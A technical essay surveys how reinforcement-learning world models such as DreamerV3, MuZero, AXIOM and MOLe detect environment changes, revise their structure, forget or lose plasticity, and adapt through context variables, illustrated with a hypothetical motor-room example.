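In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) argue that variety in the data matters more than causal structure. They recorded expert agents on three coordination tasks and replaced a fraction $\sigma$ of each agent's actions with random ones, which breaks the link between hidden intentions and actions. They trained 1,240 models and tested them on agents whose behaviour was far from the demonstrations. As $\sigma$ rose, the error fell by up to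 a factor of 100.

Models with better causal graphs also made better predictions, but only because both improved with $\sigma$. Among models trained at the same $\sigma$, graph quality made no difference, and a model without a graph did as well as one with a graph when agents could see the whole state. A graph helped when agents saw only part of the state or when the layout changed, and models with a corrupted graph did worse than models without one.

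Madapathi's training data were also full of random interventions, yet structure still helped. The two results are compatible because Ghosh and colleagues tested new behaviour made up of actions that random play can cover, whereas Madapathi tested combinations that were absent from training. Varied data may be enough for the first kind of test, while structure helps the model combine effects it learned separately. Covering every combination soon takes a lot of data. For example, if three agents each act randomly 10% of the time, all three do so together on only one step in 1,000.

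Dreamer 4 provides some informal support for relying on data. Hafner and colleagues had a person try 16 tasks inside its model of Minecraft, such as placing blocks and riding boats. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in an earlier model called Oasis. This shows the model responds sensibly to a new player's actions. But these are ordinary Minecraft activities, and the score doesn't show whether the real game would have responded the same way.

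### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Two studies of sequence models offer a useful comparison, although these models only continue a sequence and don't choose actions. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law is

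$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

but the formulas they recovered made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

Liu and colleagues found in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that what a transformer learns about planetary motion depends on a few design choices. When they had it predict continuous coordinates instead of discrete tokens, and added noise to its inputs to limit the buildup of errors, it learned to fit an ellipse to each planet's past path, as Kepler did. When they also restricted its view to the immediate past, it developed internal representations of force.

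A model can predict an undisturbed orbit by extending the ellipse or by computing forces. If the star suddenly lost half its mass, extending the old ellipse would give the wrong answer, while computing forces could give the right one once the model received the new mass. DreamerV3 and MuZero predict one step at a time, but this doesn't force them to learn to compute forces. Their latent states can summarise many earlier observations, so they could in principle store something like the shape of the ellipse.

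### What this means for MuZero and DreamerV3

MuZero and DreamerV3 can learn more than associations about the effects of their agents' own actions, because both models receive those actions as input and train on experience that includes exploration. If the agents often lit the lamp by hand, the models could learn that this doesn't open the door. Ghosh and colleagues' description of both models as learning only associations is therefore too strong for the effects of the agents' own actions.

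The evidence is less favourable for actions the agent rarely takes. MuZero's reward predictions were worse for action sequences it was unlikely to choose, and the ball in DreamerV3's frozen model of Pong behaved erratically when an unfamiliar player took over. Such errors may come from a shortage of data, a learned correlation or both, and neither experiment shows which.

For changes that the agent can't make itself, such as the caretaker fixing the door, the tests on DreamerV3 don't support a conclusion either way. The pushes suggest that DreamerV3 can keep predicting from some states produced by an outside force, but there was no baseline to show how well a causal model would have done. Even a correct model would have failed when gravity and the gears were changed. MuZero's training also lets it drop the wall colour, the variable it would need after the electrician's visit.

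## How could a system tell a lasting error from bad luck?

DreamerV3's prediction error was higher while a robot arm picked up a ball normally than after researchers altered the arm's elbow. A high error is therefore weak evidence that the environment has changed. A system needs a way to separate lasting errors from ordinary ones before it revises anything.

### Four sources of surprise

The surprise of an outcome is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. An outcome with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has 4.61. In the motor room, surprise can come from four sources.

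| Source | Example | What reduces the surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The motor runs at random, and the agent hasn't seen the lamp | Nothing |
| Too little data | The agent has lit the lamp by hand only twice | More visits of the same kind |
| Changed parameter | The motors now run on nine visits out of ten | A new estimate of the rate |
| Missing variable | The door now follows the wall colour, which the model leaves out | Adding the wall colour |

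The usual name for noise is aleatoric uncertainty, while ignorance that more data would cure is epistemic uncertainty.

A model's probabilities also imply how large its surprise should be on average. If it gives the door a probability of 0.5, its surprise should average 0.69 nats per visit, and for most models a lasting average above the expected one means that the probabilities are wrong. But a change need not raise the average. If the motors start running on nine visits out of ten, a model that still gives 0.5 before looking at the lamp still averages 0.69, because at 0.5 both outcomes are equally surprising. A rival model that gives 0.9 would average 0.37 nats less per visit, so comparing two models can reveal an error that doesn't show up in one model's average surprise.

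A missing variable can also look like noise. Suppose the model gives the door a probability of 0.99 when the lamp is lit, and the electrician then makes the door follow the walls. The surprise is now 4.61 nats on half of those visits. If the model lowers its estimate to 0.5, the surprise falls to 0.69, which is the expected surprise for a correct model of a random door, and the warning stops. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) makes the general point that a quantity a model can't identify from its inputs behaves like irreducible noise to that model, even if it is perfectly predictable in the world.

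### What DreamerV3 and MuZero can check

DreamerV3 can compare its prior with its posterior at every step, using the same KL divergence as in training. It can also decode the prior's prediction and compare it with the actual image, or compare predicted and received rewards. It doesn't need its prior or decoders to act, so a monitor has to run them separately. Even a perfect model has a nonzero divergence, because seeing the lamp upon entry always adds 0.69 nats. The divergence also misses anything the encoder doesn't record, while pixel error barely changes if the model gets a small lamp wrong.

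MuZero does not predict observations. It can check its reward predictions as rewards arrive, and its value estimates once later rewards come in. An agent that leaves whenever it finds the lamp dark expects no reward and gets none, so it would never notice that the door now opens when the lamp is dark.

The distance between predicted and encoded latent states can signal an error only if training pushes the two to match. MuZero's loss doesn't do this, so the distance could trigger an alarm even when nothing had changed. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes a version of MuZero with an added loss that pulls predicted states toward encoded ones, as EfficientZero's consistency loss does, which makes the distance usable as an error signal.

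Another signal for MuZero-like models needs no new observation at all. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimate the value of one state several times, with rollouts of different lengths:

$$\hat v^k(z^0) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i \hat r^i + \gamma^k v(z^k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 5$$

If the model and the value function are both right, all six estimates agree. In an agent with a MuZero-style model, the estimates disagreed more on unseen levels of five video games than on training levels, and disagreed less as the number of training levels grew. Comparing the estimates can therefore detect too little training data. It wouldn't detect the electrician's work, because from a lit lamp every rollout length still predicts a value of about 1, so the estimates agree even though they are wrong half the time.

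### A door that opens every third step

Suppose the lamp is dark and the agent stays to watch the door. The old model gives the door a probability of 0.05 of being open at each step. One day the door begins to open at every third step. A rival model gives it a probability of 1/3 at each step. The log-likelihood ratio adds up how much better the rival predicts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{open:}\quad & \ln\frac{1/3}{0.05} = +1.90\\
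\text{shut:}\quad & \ln\frac{2/3}{0.95} = -0.35
\end{aligned}
$$

Every two shut steps and one open step add about 1.19 to the total. It is 3.57 after nine steps and 4.76 after twelve, so it passes $\ln 100 = 4.61$ at step 12. The observations are then more than 100 times as probable under the rival as under the old model.

In practice, nobody knows when the change will come, and a long quiet period would drive the total far below zero. The CUSUM method solves this by never letting the total fall below zero:

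$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + L_t)$$

where $L_t$ is the contribution of step $t$. It also raises the alarm at step 12 here. If the door opens only once, by a fluke, $W$ jumps to 1.90 and returns to zero after six shut steps. Bad luck fades from the total, while a lasting error accumulates. (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ε-WM*, build a similar distinction into a world model, with one internal state that decays and another that persists.)

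Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, set out what the threshold guarantees. With a threshold of $|\ln \alpha|$, false alarms come at most once every $1/\alpha$ steps on average, and the delay before a true alarm is roughly

$$\frac{|\ln \alpha|}{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}})}$$

For the door, the divergence is 0.40 nats per step, which gives a detection delay of 11.6 steps for $\alpha = 0.01$. That setting allows a false alarm every 100 steps, too many for an agent that runs for days. Alegre and colleagues use a threshold of 100, which makes false alarms negligible but would increase the detection delay for the door to about 250 steps.

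The calculation requires someone to supply the rival's 1/3. Alegre and colleagues' method, MBCD, avoids this by using a generic rival whose prediction is assumed to miss each observation by a fixed number $\delta$ of standard deviations. For a single predicted quantity, an observation $m$ standard deviations from the old model's prediction contributes $(m^2 - \delta^2)/2$. Repeated large errors raise the total whatever their cause, but the generic rival provides no actual predictions, so MBCD has to train a new model after the alarm.

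MBCD was tested on a simulated running robot that faced joint failures, changes in target speed or a headwind. It detected most changes within a few steps and recognised conditions it had met before. It never created a separate model for the wind, because the wind barely changed how the robot moved. MBCD also needs a warm-up period in each new condition, because it can't detect a departure from a model it hasn't yet learned.

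### Detectors in Dreamer-style models

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, remove the threshold altogether. Their detector for DreamerV2, DreamerV3's predecessor, raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)] \le\ & \mathrm{KL}[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0)]\\
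& - \mathrm{KL}[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,q(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $h_0$ is a blank memory. The left side measures the difference between the model's prediction from memory and what it inferred after receiving the picture. The right side measures how much the picture helps a model with no memory. In a familiar environment, predictions from memory are accurate, so the left side stays small.

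The detector's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment, while an earlier ensemble method averaged 31% on Atari games and 28% on simulated robots. The detector immediately detected a change in the colour of the cars in Freeway, but took 46 steps to detect altered gravity in Seaquest. Zollicoffer and colleagues also measured how well the raw scores separate changed from normal steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was at least 0.96 for changed friction under a walking robot, but only 0.51 for changed damping in a four-legged robot.

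The same detector mistook a lack of data for a real change. When the researchers disabled the goal in a small maze, the detector often reacted instead to the back of a door, which the agent had never had a reason to look at. Its accuracy was 49%, and rose to 91% after the agent had trained from both sides of the door.

Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, applies CUSUM to DreamerV3 without a rival model. The detector measures how many standard deviations the dynamics loss is above its moving average, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running total. When Yang doubled gravity for a walking robot, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later in all three runs, with no earlier false alarms. The moving average keeps the agent's own learning from triggering the detector, but it would also hide a gradual change. One-step surprise on new experience proved too noisy, so Yang used the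 loss from training updates. A system with fixed weights makes no such updates, so it would have to compute a comparable average separately.

Noise makes one-step errors a poor guide, and they can also rise very little when a rule changes. In the row of cells that Pan used to test new rules, the DreamerV3-style model's one-step error rose only from 0.12 to 0.15.

Averaging can also hide a change. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, monitor DreamerV3's errors in predicting observations and rewards, averaged over 15 steps, and treat anything beyond three standard deviations as a change. When they put socks on the rear wheels of a real model car, it began to spin out in corners and reward fell by about 20%, but the observation error averaged over all variables barely moved. Only the error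 for the car's turning speed had a clear peak. This is one reason to monitor both signals. Rewards can be rare or late, and observation errors don't show whether a change matters for the task.

### Models that agree and are wrong

Another common signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same task from different starting points or samples of data. Where data are scarce, little constrains the models' predictions, so they vary more. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) used this disagreement to send a Dreamer-type agent to places its model hadn't yet learned.

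Khan and Šiljak tested whether disagreement also reveals changed physics. They trained three predictors for DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a fixed image encoder, on a task where a robot pushes a block. The table shows how each signal changed relative to an identical run without the alteration.

| Alteration | True error in the block's position | Surprise after the next frame | Disagreement |
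|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| Higher friction | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |

The predictors agreed more on the slippery floor, even though their errors were larger there. Changing only the lighting raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did. Khan and Šiljak concluded that the method failed because the predictors didn't use motion. Removing all signs of motion from the input frames changed the prediction error by a few percent at most, yet the way the block slid was the only evidence of the new floor. A larger or more varied ensemble wouldn't help if none of its members used that evidence. The released DINO-WM model, which had far more training than these predictors, didn't use motion either.

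Disagreement was still useful on the normal floor, where it ranked one-step errors fairly well (a Spearman correlation of 0.56). In the motor room, five models trained before the rewiring would disagree about what happens when the agent lights the lamp by hand, if it had rarely tried that. But when the agent found the lamp already lit, all five would predict an open door with high confidence, however the electrician had changed the wiring. Surprise measured once the door came into view would reveal the error, but only after the agent had walked there.

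### Withholding a poor model

A system can use an error signal to decide whether to plan at all. *CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a controller that learns a graph of how variables affect one another and uses it to advise a policy. A reliability check divides the graph's one-step prediction error by the variance of what it predicts. In tasks with two actions, the advice gets full weight if this ratio is 0.35 or less and none if it is 0.70 or more.

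In CartPole, the advice passed the check in seven of ten runs. In Pendulum, CausalNav withheld planning in all ten. Withholding it was right, because forcing a stronger planner on during development had lowered return by 54 points with normal physics and by 34 with a heavier, longer pendulum. Zhang and colleagues attribute the withholding to prediction error, but CausalNav switches planning off in any task with more than two actions, and their version of Pendulum has five, so the result is weak evidence for the check. The check also sets the weight only once, after 48 training updates, so it can't respond to later changes in the environment.

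### Comparing a network with an ideal believer

None of these experiments shows how much evidence a network should need before it gives up a familiar rule. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built text puzzles in which the right answer is known exactly. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. A failed key looks the same either way. After $k$ failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

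$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

which rises from 5% to 21%, 57% and 87% over three failures. Each failure multiplies the odds by five. If only one attempt is left after two failures, the hammer works with probability 0.57 and the key with probability $0.43 \times 0.8 \approx 0.35$, so the agent should switch.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games by a player that switched tools with these probabilities. The models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, almost the same as the ideal believer. Their weights were fixed during each game, so the count of failures was in their activations. Reinforcement learning then moved the figures to 10% and 77%. These are less accurate as beliefs but lead to better decisions, because the reward depends only on choosing the better tool.

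Reinforcement learning had this effect only if the models already switched often enough to be rewarded for it. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it even rarer. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four or eight times as much training.

These models could tell bad luck from a lasting change in an easy version of the problem. The hammer lay next to the chest in every game, and the training games included changed locks. So the models only had to weigh a known alternative, as in the door calculation, rather than come up with one.

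### Why an alarm doesn't identify what is missing

A system can't tell from the size of its prediction error alone whether a scene's appearance or its physics has changed. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that recolouring a scene raised LeWorldModel's prediction error while the physical state stayed the same.

A rival model that wins the comparison can still be wrong about the cause. The model that gives the door a 1/3 chance of opening at each step has an expected surprise of 0.64 nats per step, and a door that opens at every third step produces exactly that average. By this measure the model fits perfectly and the remaining surprise is noise, yet a model that counts steps could predict every opening. A monitor that only averages surprise misses this pattern because it discards the order of the openings, which would show that the door never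 opens twice in a row.

A test for repeated openings would reveal the pattern, but someone would have to think of running it. Even then, a timer in the door and a second motor running on a three-step cycle would produce identical observations. The agent would need a different experiment to distinguish them, such as cutting the power to the motors and seeing whether the door still opens.

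## What can further training change in a world model's structure?

A detector can signal a problem without identifying what the model is missing. Gradient training, the usual way to correct a network, doesn't need that information, because each update moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Training leaves the architecture unchanged but can change which variables a prediction depends on.

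Suppose DreamerV3's latent state records both the lamp, $l$, which is $+1$ when lit and $-1$ when dark, and the wall colour, $c$, which is $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. In a very simple dynamics model, the predicted probability of an open door could be

$$P(\text{open}) = \sigma(w_l\, l + w_c\, c), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Before the electrician's visit, $w_l = 4.6$ and $w_c = 0$, so the model gives a probability of 0.99 that the door is open when the lamp is lit and 0.01 when it is dark. After the visit, the door is open when the walls are red. If the loss is the surprise of each outcome and all four combinations of lamp and colour are equally common, the average update lowers $w_l$ and raises $w_c$ by almost the same amount. With a step size of 0.1, the two weights are equal after about 56 updates, and the model gives a probability of 0.5 whenever the old and new rules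 disagree. It takes roughly 1,000 more updates to reach 99% for the new rule in those cases, because the updates shrink along with the error. Training has then revised the model's structure without changing the number of weights, because the model's prediction for the door now depends on the walls instead of the lamp.

MuZero may have more to learn, because its encoder may have dropped the colour. For the colour to affect the predicted door through one latent number, the encoder needs a weight $u$ from the colour to that number, and the dynamics model needs a weight $v$ from the number to the door. The strength of the link is $uv$. The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$ and vice versa, so if both are exactly zero, neither can change. If small values are left over, training can change the weights, but slowly at first.

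The old data are another obstacle. When the lamp was lit and the walls were blue, the door was always open before the rewiring, but now it is always shut. If the replay buffer holds 1,000 visits from before the rewiring and 100 from after it, a model trained evenly on the whole buffer learns a probability of about 0.91 that the door is open in that case. Deleting the old visits would solve this problem, but the model could then forget things that are still true, such as the layout of the room.

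A system can also change its weights without revising its structure. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a world model that uses gradient updates during an episode to store what has happened in that episode. In the motor room, this would be like storing who lit the lamp in the weights.

### Which part of a Dreamer-type agent forgets

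Training a network only on new experience can destroy what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy for Dreamer-type agents is to keep all past experience in the replay buffer, on the assumption that if the world model stays accurate, the policy will be preserved too. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) tested that assumption by measuring the parts of the agent separately.

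The agent was a small DreamerV3 with 17 million parameters in its world model. It learned four grid-world puzzles one after another and never deleted any experience. Nijjer ran the sequence with three random seeds and counted a run as successful if the agent finished with an average score of at least 0.6 on every puzzle. All three runs failed because performance collapsed on the second puzzle, SimpleCrossing, where the final scores were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. The agent kept its skill at the other three puzzles.

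The world model had hardly forgotten SimpleCrossing. One test measured the difference between the rewards it predicted at moments of success and those it predicted at moments without reward. By the end of the sequence, this difference was 99%, 106% and 101% of its value just after the agent learned the puzzle. The model also still detected when episodes ended, and the critic still gave high values to states from old tasks. These tests don't directly measure how well the model predicted the next state, but Nijjer's next experiment depended on those predictions.

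Nijjer froze the final world model and retrained only the actor, using imagined rollouts that started from stored SimpleCrossing states. DreamerV3's usual reinforcement learning failed with all three seeds. One actor reached 0.84 but fell back to 0.38, one collapsed to 0 and lost another skill, and one never exceeded 0.57. Retraining worked with all three seeds when the actor instead imagined many rollouts and learned to imitate the best quarter, as scored by the frozen model and critic. The three actors' scores in the real puzzle rose to 0.85, 0.92 and 0.85 without any new experience.

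The frozen model therefore contained enough to restore the skill, but the usual training method failed to extract it. So although the frozen models in the Pong experiments did lose the ball, the poor play of new policies trained inside them isn't enough to show that the models were at fault.

When Nijjer repeated the imitation step throughout training, all three runs kept all four skills, and three further runs kept eight skills. Imitating successful real episodes from the buffer also preserved all four skills, but the average score on SimpleCrossing was 0.68 instead of 0.82.

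Two earlier tests show how closely the actor and the world model depend on each other. Nijjer trained agents on two tasks in sequence without replay. In one test, Nijjer froze the actor after the first task and let the world model continue training. The actor's score on the first task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07 because the latent states it received had changed, even though its own weights hadn't. This is direct evidence that training can change what a latent state's numbers represent, and that this can break a component that relies on them. In the other test, Nijjer froze the world model instead, and the agent couldn't learn the second task because it could simulate only the first. Nijjer ran this test with one seed and stopped it early.

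Replay probably worked so well for the world model because the puzzles look different from one another. A simple classifier could identify the puzzle almost perfectly from the encoder's output, so one model could learn a separate rule for each. But the motor room looks the same before and after the rewiring, so keeping all the old data would preserve a rule that is no longer true, unless the model learned to infer the current wiring from recent visits.

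### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, whether or not it remembers old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024) trained image classifiers to tell two kinds of object apart, then repeated this with new pairs in a long series of equally difficult tasks. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

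The same thing happened to a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk with PPO, a standard model-free method. Dohare and colleagues changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot did well until the first change and worse after each later one. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. A dormant unit passes on almost no gradient, so training can't easily give it a new use, much as it can't strengthen a link whose two weights are zero.

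The remedy that worked best, continual backpropagation, regularly gives a small fraction of the least-used units new random weights. In the motor room, a reset unit might respond slightly to the wall colour, and gradient descent could then strengthen that response. Continual backpropagation combined with a mild penalty on large weights let the robot keep adapting.

Larger networks seem to delay plasticity loss rather than avoid it. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (June 2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. The 5-million-parameter model learned Vietnamese more slowly after each additional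 cycle. The 83-million-parameter model began to slow down only after the seventh cycle, or 280 billion tokens. The delay grew less than in proportion to model size. The researchers also found plasticity loss when they mixed the languages instead of switching between them.

It is uncertain how much plasticity loss matters for a world model. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found much less of it when tasks changed gradually, and argue that the usual tests exaggerate it by switching tasks abruptly. Some changes are gradual, such as a motor wearing out, though the electrician's visit is abrupt. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), continual backpropagation generally didn't improve a model-free agent on simulated robot tasks, which suggests that forgetting was the bigger problem there. None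 of these studies tested the world models of DreamerV3 or MuZero. Nijjer's agent showed no sign of slower learning over eight tasks, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues warn that eight may be too few to reveal plasticity loss.

### Adding parts to the model

A system can add new parts for new knowledge instead of reusing old ones. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that giving every task its own model avoids forgetting only by using ever more storage and computation. They list ten desirable properties for a continually learning agent, including revising its world model throughout its life, and they know of no published agent that has shown all ten together.

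*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes MIST-WM, a system that adds 32 numbers to DreamerV3's latent state whenever the agent moves to a new task. A state of 512 numbers therefore grows to 544 for the second task. The new numbers start with random weights, and training can make them represent any feature that the encoder can compute from the pictures. A learned mask then selects the numbers needed to predict the reward, and the policy receives only those.

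MIST-WM grows only when the task changes. It adds 32 numbers to its latent state for each new task, whether the task involves several new variables or none, and adds nothing in response to a large prediction error within a task. The designers also arranged environments to expose particular variables, such as by providing two cubes of different weights so that the agent could discover mass. In a block-stacking task, the latent numbers matched the positions and orientations of the cubes and the gripper well, but didn't identify the size of the cubes or whether the gripper was open. The main ablations varied the exploration method, the loss terms, the encoder and the order of tasks. They didn't compare a growing latent state with a fixed one, so they don't show how much the growth helped.

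In the motor room, the mask would matter more than the extra numbers. Reconstruction would keep the wall colour in the full latent state, but the mask could hide it from the policy because the colour didn't affect the original reward. After the rewiring, a new mask could make the colour available to the policy again only if someone told the system the task had changed.

### Adding a whole new model

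MOLe, which Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018) introduced in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, decides for itself when to grow. It keeps a collection of neural networks, each a complete dynamics model for one situation. At every step it compares the existing networks with a new candidate, using their predictions of the last few transitions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{existing network } i:\quad & \text{score} = n_i \times p_i(\text{recent data})\\
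\text{new candidate}:\quad & \text{score} = \alpha \times p_{\text{new}}(\text{recent data})
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $n_i$ is the expected number of earlier steps that belonged to network $i$, and $\alpha$ controls how readily MOLe adds a network. If the candidate has the highest score, MOLe adds it to the collection.

Suppose the old network has accounted for 200 visits to the motor room and $\alpha$ is 1, so it starts with a 200-to-1 advantage over a new candidate. On a visit where the lamp is lit but the door is shut, the old network gives the outcome a probability of 0.01 and the candidate gives it 0.5. That ratio of 50 is too small to overcome the advantage. With two such visits in the recent data, the ratio is 2,500, so MOLe adds the candidate.

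All the networks have the same inputs, outputs and layers. Each candidate starts from weights that were trained earlier to adapt to many situations in a few gradient steps, and it takes such steps on recent data before the comparison. A new network can learn a new relation between the variables it receives, such as how a door depends on the colour of the walls. But if the designers left wall colour out of the inputs, no network that MOLe adds will receive it.

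Nagabandi and colleagues tested MOLe on simulated robots whose motors or legs failed partway through a run. It added networks for the failures and returned to the old network when normal conditions came back. By then, a single network that kept training had forgotten how to walk normally. On hills of varying steepness, MOLe never added a second network, because the first could adapt to every slope with a few updates. The number of networks depends on what the starting weights can already handle, so it isn't a count of the kinds of situation the robot meets.

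### Growth without gradients

AXIOM (Heins et al., 2025) is an agent that learns simple video games without neural networks. It uses four collections of components. The first groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts objects into types by colour and shape. The third describes patterns of motion, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth predicts which pattern an object will follow, and what reward will result, from inputs such as the object's position, the type and distance of the nearest object, and the agent's action.

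For each new data point $y$, AXIOM finds the component that predicts it best. It adds a new component if even the best one falls below a threshold:

$$\max_c\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(y \mid \theta_c)\right] < \ln p_0(y) + \ln \alpha$$

where $\theta_c$ are the parameters of component $c$ and $p_0$ is the prediction of an empty component. If the empty component gives the data point a density of 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, AXIOM adds a component when no existing one gives it more than about 0.001. One unexpected event can be enough.

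This produces many narrow rules, so every 500 frames AXIOM tries to merge pairs of components in the fourth collection. It keeps a merger if the combined component does better on a measure that balances accuracy and simplicity. For example, after the agent has missed a ball at several points along the bottom of the screen, merging can produce the general rule that the agent loses points when a ball reaches the bottom. Without merging, AXIOM's total reward fell from 190 to 45 in one game and from 206 to 48 in another. It rose in a third game, where early merging had discouraged exploration.

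Over 10,000 steps of play, AXIOM scored higher than DreamerV3 in seven of ten games, the same in one and lower in two. Its largest lead was in the game Gold, where it scored 190 and DreamerV3 scored −21. But Heins and colleagues designed the games around simple coloured objects, which suits AXIOM's built-in assumptions. DreamerV3 also improved with more practice.

In one test, the researchers changed the colours of all the objects after 5,000 steps. AXIOM added new object types and had to relearn how they moved, although only their appearance had changed. Its score dipped and then recovered. Making it identify objects by shape alone avoided most of the loss, but the researchers had to know that colour was irrelevant, and ignoring colour in the same way would be harmful in the rewired motor room.

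AXIOM can add objects, types, motions and interactions, up to a maximum number of each. It can't add a fifth kind of component or a new kind of input. It would have trouble with a second motor behind the wall, because it can only add objects that appear in the pixels. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered these core assumptions and that AXIOM didn't discover them.

AXIOM is a borderline case of revision with fixed weights. It uses no gradient descent, but its learned parameters still change, because after every frame it updates the stored averages and counts that define its components. One could instead call the components an external memory, since people can inspect them and AXIOM can add or merge them while it plays. In that case, AXIOM has no trained network whose weights could stay fixed. Its only fixed part is the procedure its designers wrote for adding, updating and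 merging components.

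## What can a world model adapt while its weights stay fixed?

AXIOM adapts by changing its stored parameters, but a neural network can adapt through its activations while its weights stay fixed. If it was trained on many different environments, its activations can function as a learning algorithm.

### Learning in the activations

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on randomly drawn environments. The agent played several episodes in each environment, keeping its hidden state from one episode to the next, and the hidden state was cleared before the next environment was drawn. Because training rewarded the total score over all the episodes in an environment, it favoured weights that made the agent use the early ones to find out what the environment was like. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as slow learning in the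 weights and fast adaptation in the hidden state.

One test used slot machines whose chances of paying out were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 5 machines and 10 pulls, the trained network won 6.7 times on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a nearly optimal method designed by hand. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 439 times and the index 464. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore implement a better algorithm than the one it had learned through reinforcement learning.

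A world model can learn to adapt in the same way. Suppose it trains on thousands of buildings, each with its own probability that the motor runs, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent visits each building many times, and the hidden state persists between visits. After $s$ runs in $n$ visits, the prediction with the lowest average surprise is $(1+s)/(2+n)$, the same estimate as before for an unknown rate. Three runs in four visits give 4/6, or about 0.67. The hidden state only needs to store the numbers of runs and visits, or something equivalent, so the weights don't have to change.

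The prior comes from the training buildings. For a second network, trained only in buildings where each motor ran at a rate of either 0.2 or 0.8, the best prediction after the same four visits would be 13/17, or about 0.76. In a new building with a rate of 0.5, the first network's estimate would settle near 0.5, but the second's would keep swinging between 0.2 and 0.8, however many visits the agent made.

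### Choosing from a fixed family

We can write a model of this kind as

$$\hat s_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t;\, c_t), \qquad c_t = g_\theta(\text{history up to } t)$$

where $\theta$ are the weights and $c_t$ is a context variable that summarises what the history reveals about the environment. Once training ends, $\theta$ defines a family of models, one for each possible value of $c$. Adaptation chooses a member of that family and can't add one. Many recurrent networks mix $s$ and $c$ in a single hidden vector, but the same limit applies, since the function from histories to predictions is fixed.

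Adaptation can therefore fail either because the family contains no model that fits the new environment or because it contains one that $g_\theta$ never selects.

Predicting each opening of the door that opens at every third step requires counting the steps since the last opening, so no member of the family can do it if $c$ holds only a rate. A recurrent network can keep such a count in principle. But if every door in training opened at random, the order of the openings carried no information, so training did not reward counting. Training on doors with periods of two to five steps would reward it. A door with a period of seven would then test whether the network had learned to count in general or only to recognise the four periods in its training.

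The context variable also can't restore a distinction that $s$ has lost, such as the wall colour if MuZero's encoder has dropped it.

### Earlier models with a context variable

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to dynamics models for robots. Their recurrent version, ReBAL, reads a short stretch of recent steps into its hidden state and predicts the next few. The other, GrBAL, takes gradient steps, so its weights change. Both versions assume that the training and test environments come from the same distribution and share a common structure.

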